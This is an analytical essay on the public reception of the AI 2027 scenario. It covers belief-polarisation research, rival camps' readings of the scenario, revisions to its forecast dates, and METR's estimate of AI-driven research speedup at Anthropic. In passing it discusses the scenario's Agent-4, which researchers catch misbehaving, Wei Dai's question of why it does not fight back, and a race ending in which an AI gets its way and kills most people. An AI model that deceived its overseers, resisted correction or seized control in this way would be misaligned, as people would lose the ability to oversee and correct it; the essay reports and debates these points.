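Students who supported the death penalty also said they were now more in favour of it, and opponents said they were more against it. But the researchers had asked the students how much they thought they had changed, rather than comparing their answers to the same question before and after. Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (1993). People again reported that they had become more extreme, but comparing their earlier and later attitudes didn't show the same polarisation.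 A reader who says AI 2027 made him more sceptical may likewise be wrong about how his views changed.

Later researchers looked for readers whose beliefs move away from the evidence they are shown. Interest in this "backfire effect" grew after Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in *When Corrections Fail* (2010) that some conservatives who read a correction became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people for *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) and found that none backfired.

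Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock studied opinions as well as facts in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018). In three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, they randomly varied the evidence people saw, which gave them the comparison that the 1979 experiment lacked. They found no evidence that people moved away from information they disagreed with, even in conditions chosen to encourage that reaction.

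Even a reader who calls AI 2027 absurd may therefore find its claim slightly more plausible than before. These experiments make it unlikely that most scenarios backfire on most readers. However, the experiments mostly used short messages about present-day politics. Readers can't look up whether a story about 2027 is true, so they have to rely more on their opinion of the people who wrote it.

### When careful readers move apart

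Two readers can see the same evidence and revise their beliefs in opposite directions without either making a mistake. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp set out the conditions for this in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014). They used Bayesian probability, in which a person starts with a degree of belief and revises it according to how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence. If two people agree on how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, the evidence has to move them in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions if they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means, such as whether the source is reliable.

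A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To update, a reader converts the starting belief into odds and multiplies them by this ratio. Suppose one reader gives a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, to the claim that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. She trusts the authors and thinks they would be three times as likely to write such a story if the claim were true as if it were false. Her odds become 3 to 1, or 75%.

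Another reader starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. He suspects that the authors wrote a thriller because they had no better argument. He therefore takes the text as a sign that the case is weak and multiplies his odds by 0.8, which gives 0.8 to 9, or about 8%. The gap between the two readers has grown from 40 percentage points to about 67.

A reader can reach a ratio below 1 from ordinary assumptions about authors, without being stubborn. Suppose careful forecasters would publish such a story with 60% probability if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. Advocates would publish it with 80% probability if the claim is false, but only 64% if it is true, because they would then sometimes have hard evidence to publish instead. The table shows how the story changes the beliefs of readers with different opinions of the authors. All the numbers are invented.

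| Chance that the authors are careful forecasters | Likelihood ratio | Reader starting at 50% | Reader starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 50% | 1.24 | 55% | 12% |
| 29% | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0% | 0.8 | 44% | 8% |

On these assumptions, the story lowers a reader's estimate only if he is fairly distrustful. Someone who thinks the authors are as likely to be advocates as forecasters should still move slightly towards their claim, which fits the finding that backfire is rare.

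The first row also shows a problem with measuring polarisation. Both readers trust the authors completely and use the same ratio, but the gap between them grows from 40 to 50 percentage points. In odds, they are no further apart, since hers are nine times his both before and after reading. A researcher who looked only at the percentage-point gap would report that the text had polarised two people who responded to it in the same way. Checking whether they moved in opposite directions is safer.

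The Bayesian account doesn't excuse every sceptic or believer. It is reasonable to trust a source less when it says something that seems very unlikely, as most people would if a bathroom scale showed they had lost 20 kilos overnight. But they would be wrong to treat that reading as further evidence that their weight hadn't changed. Lord, Ross and Lepper thought their students had made this mistake by discounting a study because of what they already believed and then counting the discounted result in favour of the same belief.

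Someone who dismisses AI 2027 only because its conclusion is strange should find that conclusion about as likely as he did before reading it. To lower his estimate, he needs a separate reason to think that such a text is more likely to be written when the case for its conclusion is weak. Researchers could test how much trust in the author matters by giving people the same scenario under different authors' names and measuring their beliefs before and after.

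### Distress

Some readers worry more about how AI 2027 affects people who believe it than about whether it is persuasive. In a forum discussion of the scenario, a commenter who works in climate research said there seemed to be good evidence that such stories can harm people's mental health, but didn't describe that evidence. The commenter wanted outside experts, including critics of short timelines, to vouch for a scenario before its authors publicised it.

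One of the authors was sympathetic, but said his first priority was to work out what the future might look like and describe it clearly. He also doubted that approval from sceptics would comfort anyone, because it would make the scenario harder for frightened readers to dismiss. He hoped the slowdown ending had helped. He seems right about approval. More thorough review would help mainly if it led the authors to correct the story or state its odds more clearly. Someone who took 2027 as a firm date might well feel better after learning that the authors' own median was later.

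No study seems to have measured distress among readers of AI 2027 or a similar scenario. In the climate experiment, neither kind of letter made parents significantly more fearful, guilty or hopeful than the factual report did. Parents who read a letter from their own child felt slightly less relaxed about climate change, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. These results are mildly reassuring about the average reader, but the experiment compared the letters with another text about climate change, and the letters included a good future.

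Fear about the future can be serious. For *Climate Anxiety in Children and Young People* (2021), Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. But the survey doesn't show how much of this came from stories about the future and how much from floods, heatwaves or the news.

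An average could also hide serious harm to a few people. AI 2027's website had almost one million early visitors. If the scenario caused a serious crisis in one in a thousand of them, that would be nearly a thousand people, but an experiment with a thousand readers would be expected to include only one such case. To detect such harm, researchers would probably have to recruit people who already suffer from anxiety and follow them for weeks, with safeguards that an ordinary online survey doesn't have.

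## How opposing camps used AI 2027

A *New York Times* columnist wrote about AI 2027 the week it came out, and by the end of May 2025 people from most of the existing camps had commented on it. Many found support in it for what they already believed. Several also argued with its authors point by point, in a friendlier tone than the reviews.

### How many people it reached

A few weeks after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that almost a million people had visited the website and that 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members had also been on the *Times* podcast Hard Fork, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show and Lawfare, which covers national security law. They had given talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI.

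The team doesn't seem to have published a later visitor count. Its newsletter, which Kokotajlo runs on Substack, had over 29,000 subscribers by November 2026, though some probably joined for its later forecasts. None of these figures measures how many people read AI 2027, since a visitor may close the page after one paragraph. People who never opened it may also know the plot from a video.

### Safety advocates

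Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, was even more worried about near-term AI than the AI 2027 team. He called the scenario "quite a masterpiece" and said it would make the history books, then joked that if history books still exist after 2030, something in it may have been wrong.

The joke treats AI 2027's race ending, in which nearly everyone dies in 2030, as the forecast. It leaves out the slowdown ending and the authors' own estimates. Several of them thought human extinction was about as likely as not, and most expected superintelligence to arrive later than it does in the story.

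Max Harms of MIRI also emphasized the race ending, but he discussed the slowdown ending and explained why he thought it required too much luck to be plausible.

### Sceptics of near-term AGI

Gary Marcus had doubted for years that current methods would soon produce AGI. In late 2024 he wrote *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, which defended AI sceptics against a technology journalist who had attacked them. He also made a bet at 10 to 1 odds with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was optimistic about AI progress. They took the bet's criteria from two of Marcus's essays.

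Marcus called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in his review. His best argument is that AI 2027 never explains how each AI system leads to the next. Agent-2, for example, improves by training on data that other copies of itself produce. Marcus accepts that this works in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. But nobody can check made-up data about how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy, so he sees no reason to expect the same gains elsewhere.

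AI 2027 can reply that its plot needs AI to master coding and AI research first, and that work in those fields is easier to check than work in economics. Marcus's objection then applies to a later step, where AIs that are very good at AI research have to produce an AI that is good at everything.

His arithmetic is much weaker. He assumes that the story requires eight independent events, gives each a 5% chance, which he calls generous, and gets 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion. But the events aren't independent, and if each had a 60% chance given the ones before it, the result would be 0.6⁸, or about 1 in 60. He is also estimating the chance of a very specific ending, in which an AI keeps bioengineered creatures in offices to approve of its work. And he counts a late step as a failed one, although if reliable AI agents arrive three years late, the rest of the story may still follow on a later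 schedule.

Unlike many reviewers, Marcus read the timelines supplement, and he noticed that only one of its forecasters gave superhuman coding at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. He complains that nobody would guess this from the story. The authors agree about the odds, so this dispute is about presentation. His own view is also closer to theirs than his tone suggests. He highly doubts that AGI will arrive within three years, but "can't absolutely promise" that it won't arrive within ten.

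Marcus says in a footnote that he discusses only the darker ending, and this leads him to say, wrongly, that the scenario never considers working with China. In the slowdown ending, the United States and China sign a treaty, which his review doesn't mention. Marcus has in mind a more ambitious joint safety project, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, and AI 2027 contains nothing like that.

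The abstract of El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes AI 2027 as asserting that superintelligence "will almost certainly destroy or render humanity obsolete" within a decade. "Obsolete" is defensible, since AIs do most of the important work in both endings, but "almost certainly" is too strong. The website presents the story as one of many possible futures, and even Kokotajlo told the *Times* columnist in 2024 that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity.

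### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had been writing a newsletter called AI Snake Oil about the effects of present-day AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* came out in the same month as AI 2027, so neither work was a response to the other. Using electricity as their model, they argue that AI does good or harm only when people put it to use, which takes much longer than inventing it. In a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor gave the example of radiologists, who are still in demand even though AI reads scans.

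Narayanan and Kapoor use AI 2027 mainly as the clearest statement of the worldview they reject. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that the AI 2027 team often asks them what 2027 will look like. When they answer that it will look much like 2025, the team asks about 2035 or 2045, and considers it a weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor have no scenario to offer. They think people and institutions could still choose very different futures, so they reply that scenario forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within" the AI 2027 team's worldview.

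This is a fair reason not to write a single storyline, but they can still make dated claims, and they have made one. They expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, says little about the step that drives the plot of AI 2027, when AI takes over AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this. They think the step wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI system and a better design wouldn't remove them. Scott Alexander found the omission surprising. He replied for the AI Futures Project in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits.

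Narayanan and Kapoor thought the reply "mostly talks past us". They had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander answered that human brains evolved on the African savannah, where nobody needed an accurate election forecast, so there was no reason to think people were anywhere near the limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that human ability comes from tools and training, and they asked whether he thought they were talking about a time-travelling savannah-dweller.

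Their question is funny but doesn't settle much. They also think simple computing tools already let good forecasters extract nearly all the useful information in the available data. Alexander's point about biology doesn't address that claim, and only results from forecasting contests could test it.

### Critics focused on present harms

Paris Marx, host of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, took this side long before AI 2027. The headline of one interview, Truthout's *AI Won’t Overthrow Us, but It Will Optimize the Capitalist Death Machine*, summarises the position well. In late 2024, Marx's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* also answered the same attack on sceptics that had annoyed Marcus.

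Marx calls apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products sound more powerful than they are and draws attention away from ordinary harms. Wennerberg (2026) quotes the phrase in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* while discussing AI 2027, but Marx was writing about such scenarios in general. When Wennerberg asked at a talk for Marx's new book why people worried about extinction and people protesting against data centres have so little to do with each other, the audience laughed.

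Marcus makes a similar charge about AI 2027, calling it "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic. It could have that effect, but the charge doesn't fit what is known about the motive. Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he thought it was reckless, and in one ending the leading AI company's product kills almost everyone. The present-harms reading also leaves out that Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI to take people's jobs and make AI companies even less popular, including OpenAI, whose net approval they put at −24 already.

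### Supporters of faster development

Supporters of faster AI development were arguing for it publicly well before 2025, as the investor Marc Andreessen did in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. They seem to have written less about AI 2027 in its first months than the other camps did, perhaps because a story in which racing ends in extinction does little to support their argument.

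One reader, commenting under the team's own round-up of reactions, used AI 2027 to argue that Europe had to start building AI. He praised the scenario for describing what he had been thinking for two years and said that even a tenth of it would redraw the map. "We talk a lot, regulate fast," he complained, and he thought time was running out. He didn't mention that in the story AI development goes wrong because nobody wants to fall behind. One commenter can't represent a camp, but his comment shows how easily a reader can accept AI 2027's forecast of rapid progress and overlook the danger it describes.

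### Rivalry with China, and JD Vance

JD Vance worried about American dependence on China before he became vice president. ChinaTalk's *Vance on China, Econ, and AI* quotes him praising the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises American chip factories, as the kind of policy needed "to break our reliance on China". He spoke at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and Brundage, in *Emergency blog post*, hoped the speech meant both American parties would support better protection of AI models against theft.

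In May 2025 Vance gave an interview to the *Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had also interviewed Kokotajlo that month. Vance said he didn't know whether America could pause AI, because China might not pause too.

Accounts differ on whether Vance was talking about AI 2027. Marcus writes that Vance "claims to have read it", and Axios also reports that he did. A Romanian summary of a *Guardian* article, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, says only that he seemed to refer to it. He probably had it in mind, given Douthat's other guest. But that doesn't show that the story changed his views, because he was already concerned about China.

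The table compares the camps' readings of AI 2027. Each quotation comes from AI 2027 and fits the camp's reading, but the camp may not have quoted those words.

| Camp | View before April 2025 | What it took from AI 2027 | A line that suits it | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | Superintelligence could kill everyone | The race ending | "a glorious future ahead of it—but not with us" | The odds, and often the slowdown ending |
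| Sceptics of near-term AGI | Current methods won't produce AGI soon | The rapid series of new AI systems | "Agent-2 is getting smarter every day" | The slowdown ending and its treaty |
| AI as normal technology | People exaggerate what AI can do | The attempt to date the future at all | "as concrete and quantitative as possible" | AI taking over AI research |
| Critics of present harms | AI will serve companies and hurt workers | The general idea of an AI apocalypse | "particle colliders, and many other wondrous constructions" | Job losses and unpopular AI companies |
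| Supporters of faster development | AI is a huge opportunity | The speed and scale of change | "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution" | The danger of racing |
| People concerned with China | America must not depend on China | The close race between two countries | "small differences in AI capabilities today" | The treaty, and an AI that kills people on both sides |

### Opposite lessons from the same race

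In AI 2027, Chinese leaders conclude that "small differences in AI capabilities today mean critical gaps in military capability tomorrow". Someone who fears China can read that sentence as a reason for America to stay ahead, while a safety advocate can read it as the mistake that gets everyone killed, because it leads both governments to trust AIs they don't understand. Marcus concludes that scenarios shouldn't be built around this conflict, because doing so encourages hawks in both countries.

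The sentence supports all of these readings because it describes what frightened people would think without endorsing it. AI 2027 shows what follows from the fear only in its endings, and both the hawks and the safety advocates skipped something useful there. In the slowdown ending, America reassesses its most advanced AI while its Chinese rival is two months behind, and still reaches superintelligence in a strong enough position to sign a treaty. That should interest hawks who think any delay means losing, as well as safety advocates who have to persuade them.

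The host of AI Explained thought AI 2027 underestimated the chance that China would catch up with the US or overtake it in the AI race. Harms thought China wouldn't clearly fall behind, so there would be no moment when it woke up to the problem. Enough readers agreed that the AI 2027 team promised a separate post defending its prediction about China.

Vance's remarks divided people who shared the concerns in AI 2027. In one forum discussion, a reader thought the scenario had completely failed if its aim was to make the White House take a pause seriously, because Vance saw a pause only as something that might help China. Another replied that Washington had been competing with China for over a decade, and that a vice president even discussing a pause was an excellent result for a single piece of writing. The second reader's assessment is fairer, because Vance had an answer about China ready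 before he had heard of AI 2027, and he didn't use it to reject a pause outright.

AI 2027 also drew some agreement with its story about spies, in which China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. Both hawks and safety advocates can conclude from the theft that American companies should guard their models better, but they disagree about what the companies should then do with the models.

### Arguments that crossed camp lines

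The camps seem to have used AI 2027 as more than ammunition, since Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote it, conceded quite a lot to Harms. They listed eight of his objections and said that many were good points. Harms expected several companies to be racing closely, whereas the scenario has one leader. They answered that most industries have a leader, and that once AI improves very fast, a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in ability. Harms also expected companies to release models as good as Agent-3, which OpenBrain keeps to itself in the scenario.

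Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued that AI progress tends to slow itself down. As AI becomes more useful, start-ups turn into cautious suppliers of business software, computing power shifts from research to serving customers, and the public objects. The AI 2027 team agreed that these effects were real, but thought most of the important work would happen behind closed doors before the effects mattered. Leicht had expected that answer, and said investors would want to see successful products before paying for ever larger data centres.

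Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that the money has to last for only about a year, and that private demonstrations would probably be enough to satisfy investors. They pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a start-up valued at $30 billion that had never released a product. It's a good example of investors' patience, but it is small compared with OpenBrain, whose data centres alone have cost $100 billion in the scenario.

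Another objection came from Wei Dai, a computer scientist, who asked why Agent-4 doesn't fight back when researchers catch it in the slowdown ending. An AI that capable should see the investigation coming, yet it lets them lock its shared memory. Kokotajlo called this a good objection that he had already considered. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might decide out of its sight. He added that the race ending depicts an AI that does get its way, so the objection may count only against the happier slowdown ending.

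Steve Newman argued that some bottleneck would hold up AI research, and both sides ended up focusing on the shortage of chips for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the best researchers at an AI company get about 10 times as much out of the same computing power as the typical employee. An AI that was ahead of the best researcher by twice that gap would get 100 times (10 × 10) as much as that researcher, which would overcome most of the shortage. This estimate assumes that greater research skill keeps increasing the gains at the same rate far beyond the human range. Greenblatt thought this was reasonable because he saw no sign of the gains slowing down within that range.

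Yitzi's rival scenario hardly produced an argument at all, because the authors had already allowed for shocks like his in their medians.

The bets made the disagreements more exact. Diego Basch bet at even odds that there would be no superhuman coder by the end of 2028, and the software executive Guillermo Rauch will judge the outcome. Anyone who thinks the milestone is less than 50% likely by then would prefer Basch's side. Lifland would have preferred it too when AI 2027 came out, because his median for the milestone was 2030.

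Jan Kulveit has bet, at 8-to-1 odds, that AI 2027 will prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post. The bet runs until April 2028, and the judges will come from a list of Zvi Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, the researcher Daniel Eth and the three best AIs at that time. Either bet can be settled without deciding which camp was right about AI.

Many reviewers neither believed AI 2027 nor ridiculed it. The *Times* columnist, whose piece The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), wasn't convinced that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills needed for general intelligence. He still thought this kind of forecasting was "worth doing". Jasmine Sun also doubted many of the predictions but valued the scenario form.

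Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told The Independent (*AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*) that he disagreed with AI 2027's timeline but welcomed the discussion. Even Marcus mostly praised the authors' intention. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) presented AI 2027 as a bold claim that had won its lead author attention. It also rejected the word "normal" for AI, which it found "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet.

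### What the two sides signed together

In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, attended a two-day workshop with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. The participants looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, listed eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk.

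All five writers thought that AGI in a strong sense, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, would probably not arrive before 2029. Those who wrote AI 2027 only barely agreed, since their median forecasts at the time ranged from 2030 to 2035. None of the five would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They all wanted independent audits of AI systems and better protection for whistleblowers, and thought a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

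Some of this agreement requires little concession. The essay says that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI and that strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal. Given the essay's definition of strong AGI, both sides can accept these claims without changing their views. They still disagree about when strong AGI will come and whether people could control a superhuman AI that doesn't share their goals. The agreement on policy is more significant, because two groups with very different expectations asked governments for several of the same things.

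In the essay, the two groups agree about the next few years because their theories don't yet predict different things, not because either side compromised. Narayanan and Kapoor think that mixing the two views produces an inconsistent one, and that if their own view is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole.

### How polarised the reception was

Most reviewers had mixed views of AI 2027. Shapira came close to calling it essential, and Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for AI, came close to calling it absurd when he told the *Times* that it wasn't grounded in scientific evidence. But there is no neutral sample of reviews. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose which critics to answer in their round-up, and they understandably preferred people who had read the supplements. A collection of angry social media posts from the same weeks would look much more divided.

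The evidence for selective citation is better, although it varies by camp. Marcus left out an ending that contradicts one of his criticisms, and his earlier position is well documented. El Louadi presented a possible future as nearly certain. Wennerberg described the AI 2027 website using its most gruesome passage, in which biological weapons kill most people within hours, and didn't mention the story's other ending, in which people survive. The evidence is weak for Marx, whose phrase wasn't about AI 2027, and for Vance, who may have read all of it and given the answer he would have given anyway.

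This commentary doesn't show that readers' beliefs diverged. Commentators write because they have strong views, and a few dozen of them can't represent almost a million visitors. Their own opinions may not have changed either, since Marcus and Shapira already disagreed about AI before they read the scenario.

AI 2027 predicts that in 2027 only 4% of Americans will name AI when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem. The host of AI Explained thought this underestimated how people would react to AI that can hack on its own. The team stood by the figure, partly because it is hard for an issue to gain share in the poll, where climate change had got 1% the month before. The poll result will show how much the public worries about AI, but not how much of that worry came from reading AI 2027.

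## What happened when the forecast dates moved

In 2025 the AI 2027 team moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier again. Because the same team made both changes within about a year, they offer a rough test of whether people on each side give welcome and unwelcome news equal weight.

### The dates, milestone by milestone

News reports often compared the team's date for one milestone with its date for a different one, which made revisions look larger than they were. The original timelines model forecast a superhuman coder. In December 2025 the team replaced that milestone with the Automated Coder, which is reached when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) passes a similar test for research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually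 all cognitive tasks.

The table gives median dates except where it gives a probability. The 2026 figures come mainly from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues.

| When | Coding automation | Later milestones |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland 2030 (superhuman coder) | Kokotajlo 2028 (intelligence explosion) |
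| November 2025 | – | 2030 to 2035 among three authors (AGI in a strong sense) |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 (Automated Coder) | 2034 in press reports (superintelligence) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | About 1.5 years earlier than in December (TED-AI) |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | Kokotajlo end of 2028, Lifland about 2030 (SAR) |
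| November 2026 | – | 2027 for every forecaster (SAR), 35–65% chance before 2028 (TED-AI) |

The forecast first changed before publication, when Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, but the story remained set in 2027. The 2026 forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

The forecasters were also much less certain than a single date suggests. In August 2026, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by October 2070. That range spans 43 years, so a change of a year or two in his median is small by comparison.

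### Early verdicts and the title

In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong. He argued that the leading companies' models were about equally good and that none had pulled away. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said events had disproved the idea that AGI was imminent. Garrison Lovely covered their reaction in MIT Technology Review.

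This was early to judge AI 2027. It describes the AI agents of mid-2025 as unreliable and little used, so a disappointing summer didn't contradict it. Sacks's point about the close race between companies was stronger, because the story has no such race.

AI 2027 added its note in November 2025, explaining that 2027 had been its authors' modal year. By then people were arguing about the title. Kokotajlo had earlier preferred "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which would have echoed his 2021 post and named no year. Critics thought a page shouldn't be called AI 2027 if its authors expected the main event later. One author later defended the title, putting most of the team's modal years at around 2027 or 2028.

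The critics have the better argument, because far more people see a title than read a footnote. A title without a year would have misled fewer readers, but it would also have made the authors easier to ignore and harder to hold to account.

A year later, the team partly undermined the note with its November 2026 update, whose full title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The words "after all" suggest that the team had once forecast 2027 and then abandoned that forecast, which is the misunderstanding the note was supposed to prevent. An intelligence explosion in 2027 would be contrary to Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast, which was that one probably wouldn't happen that year.

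### The "delay" headlines of January 2026

At the end of December 2025 the team published a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. Most of the difference came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated.

News outlets reported the new dates as a delay to the end of the world. Antena 3, retelling a *Guardian* article, ran a headline meaning that the end is coming later and AI will no longer destroy the world soon. The Hungarian site Qubit published *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), whose title means that AI isn't developing fast enough and the end of the world has to be put off. Ekko Noticias' *Un experto en IA predijo que la IA acabaría con la humanidad* said that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and that the authors were now backing down. In the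 scenario, AI kills most people in only one of the two endings, and this happens in mid-2030.

Antena 3 and Qubit noted that the new forecast had no date for human extinction. The old timelines model didn't have one either, and the only such date was in the story.

The headlines also exaggerated the change by comparing the story's date with new medians. Antena 3 contrasted the story's 2027 date for full coding automation with the early 2030s, and gave 2034 for superintelligence. Lifland's median for coding automation went from 2030 to early 2032, on slightly different definitions, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. Lifland's median had already been later than the old model's, so the model's date moved further than the forecasters' opinions did.

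Kokotajlo accepted the general point. Antena 3 quotes him as writing that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the team's timelines had already extended past 2027 when the scenario was published and were now a bit longer.

In the same article Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said that many people had moved their dates later as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. He thought the real world's "enormous inertia" would delay any complete change in society. He may be right, but the new model's later dates weren't much evidence for inertia, because they came mostly from a changed assumption about research speedups.

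Three months later the medians moved the other way. The AI Futures Project's reasons in April 2026 included METR's faster trend in time horizons, strong results from new models and rapidly growing sales of coding agents. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

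That last reason is a judgment. Lowering the bar from three years to one removes log₂3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months each, that brings the date forward by about six months on a simple exponential, even if AI progress hasn't changed. A forecaster's hopes or fears could easily affect a choice like this, whichever way the dates are moving.

### How the authors graded the story

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first nine months of the story with what happened. For each number in the story, they estimated a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means events are moving at the story's pace, and 0.5 means half that pace.

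OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. The scenario has leading companies reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, which gives a pace multiplier of about a third (two months divided by six).

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the $18 billion in the story. The story also had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5%, an increase about a fifth as large as predicted.

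In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the combined pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's. A later note raised it to about 75% based on preliminary data from July, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave 70–90%. Dividing the scenario's time since publication by the pace gives new dates. In the scenario, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence lasts through 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, which is late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly. After adjusting the 65% figure for that, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

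The combined figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while taking the predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred the lower figures. The grade for METR's time horizons was 1.04 against a typical run of the original model but 0.66 against the faulty graph on the website.

Second Thoughts, a blog, criticised the 65% for resting mainly on measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. By the authors' own estimate, the speedup AI gave to software research was only 17% of what they had predicted. The authors' side replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the story's forecast. Revenue is good evidence that people find AI useful, but the plot depends on AI speeding up AI research, which in early 2026 it was doing far less than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained that they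 had mainly lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

Nobody can yet grade the forecast that 4% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem, because it concerns Gallup's 2027 polls. It may be too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo compare their results with a 2025 forecasting survey, whose respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue but overestimated AI's prominence in public opinion, though much has happened since then. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people a month, so 4% would be about 40 people, and the margin of error would be just over one percentage point, too large for one month's poll to distinguish 4% from 3%.

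### METR's estimate

The biggest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

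METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. The result depends on the models and methods used:

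| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores of all companies' models | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's own earlier figure for its models | 1.7 |

METR's 1.9 is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other limits that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later rate look more impressive. But the figure could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research.

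METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that Anthropic hadn't simply increased its training compute faster than before. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In informal Slack polls, employees had claimed that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and doesn't yet do much research on its own.

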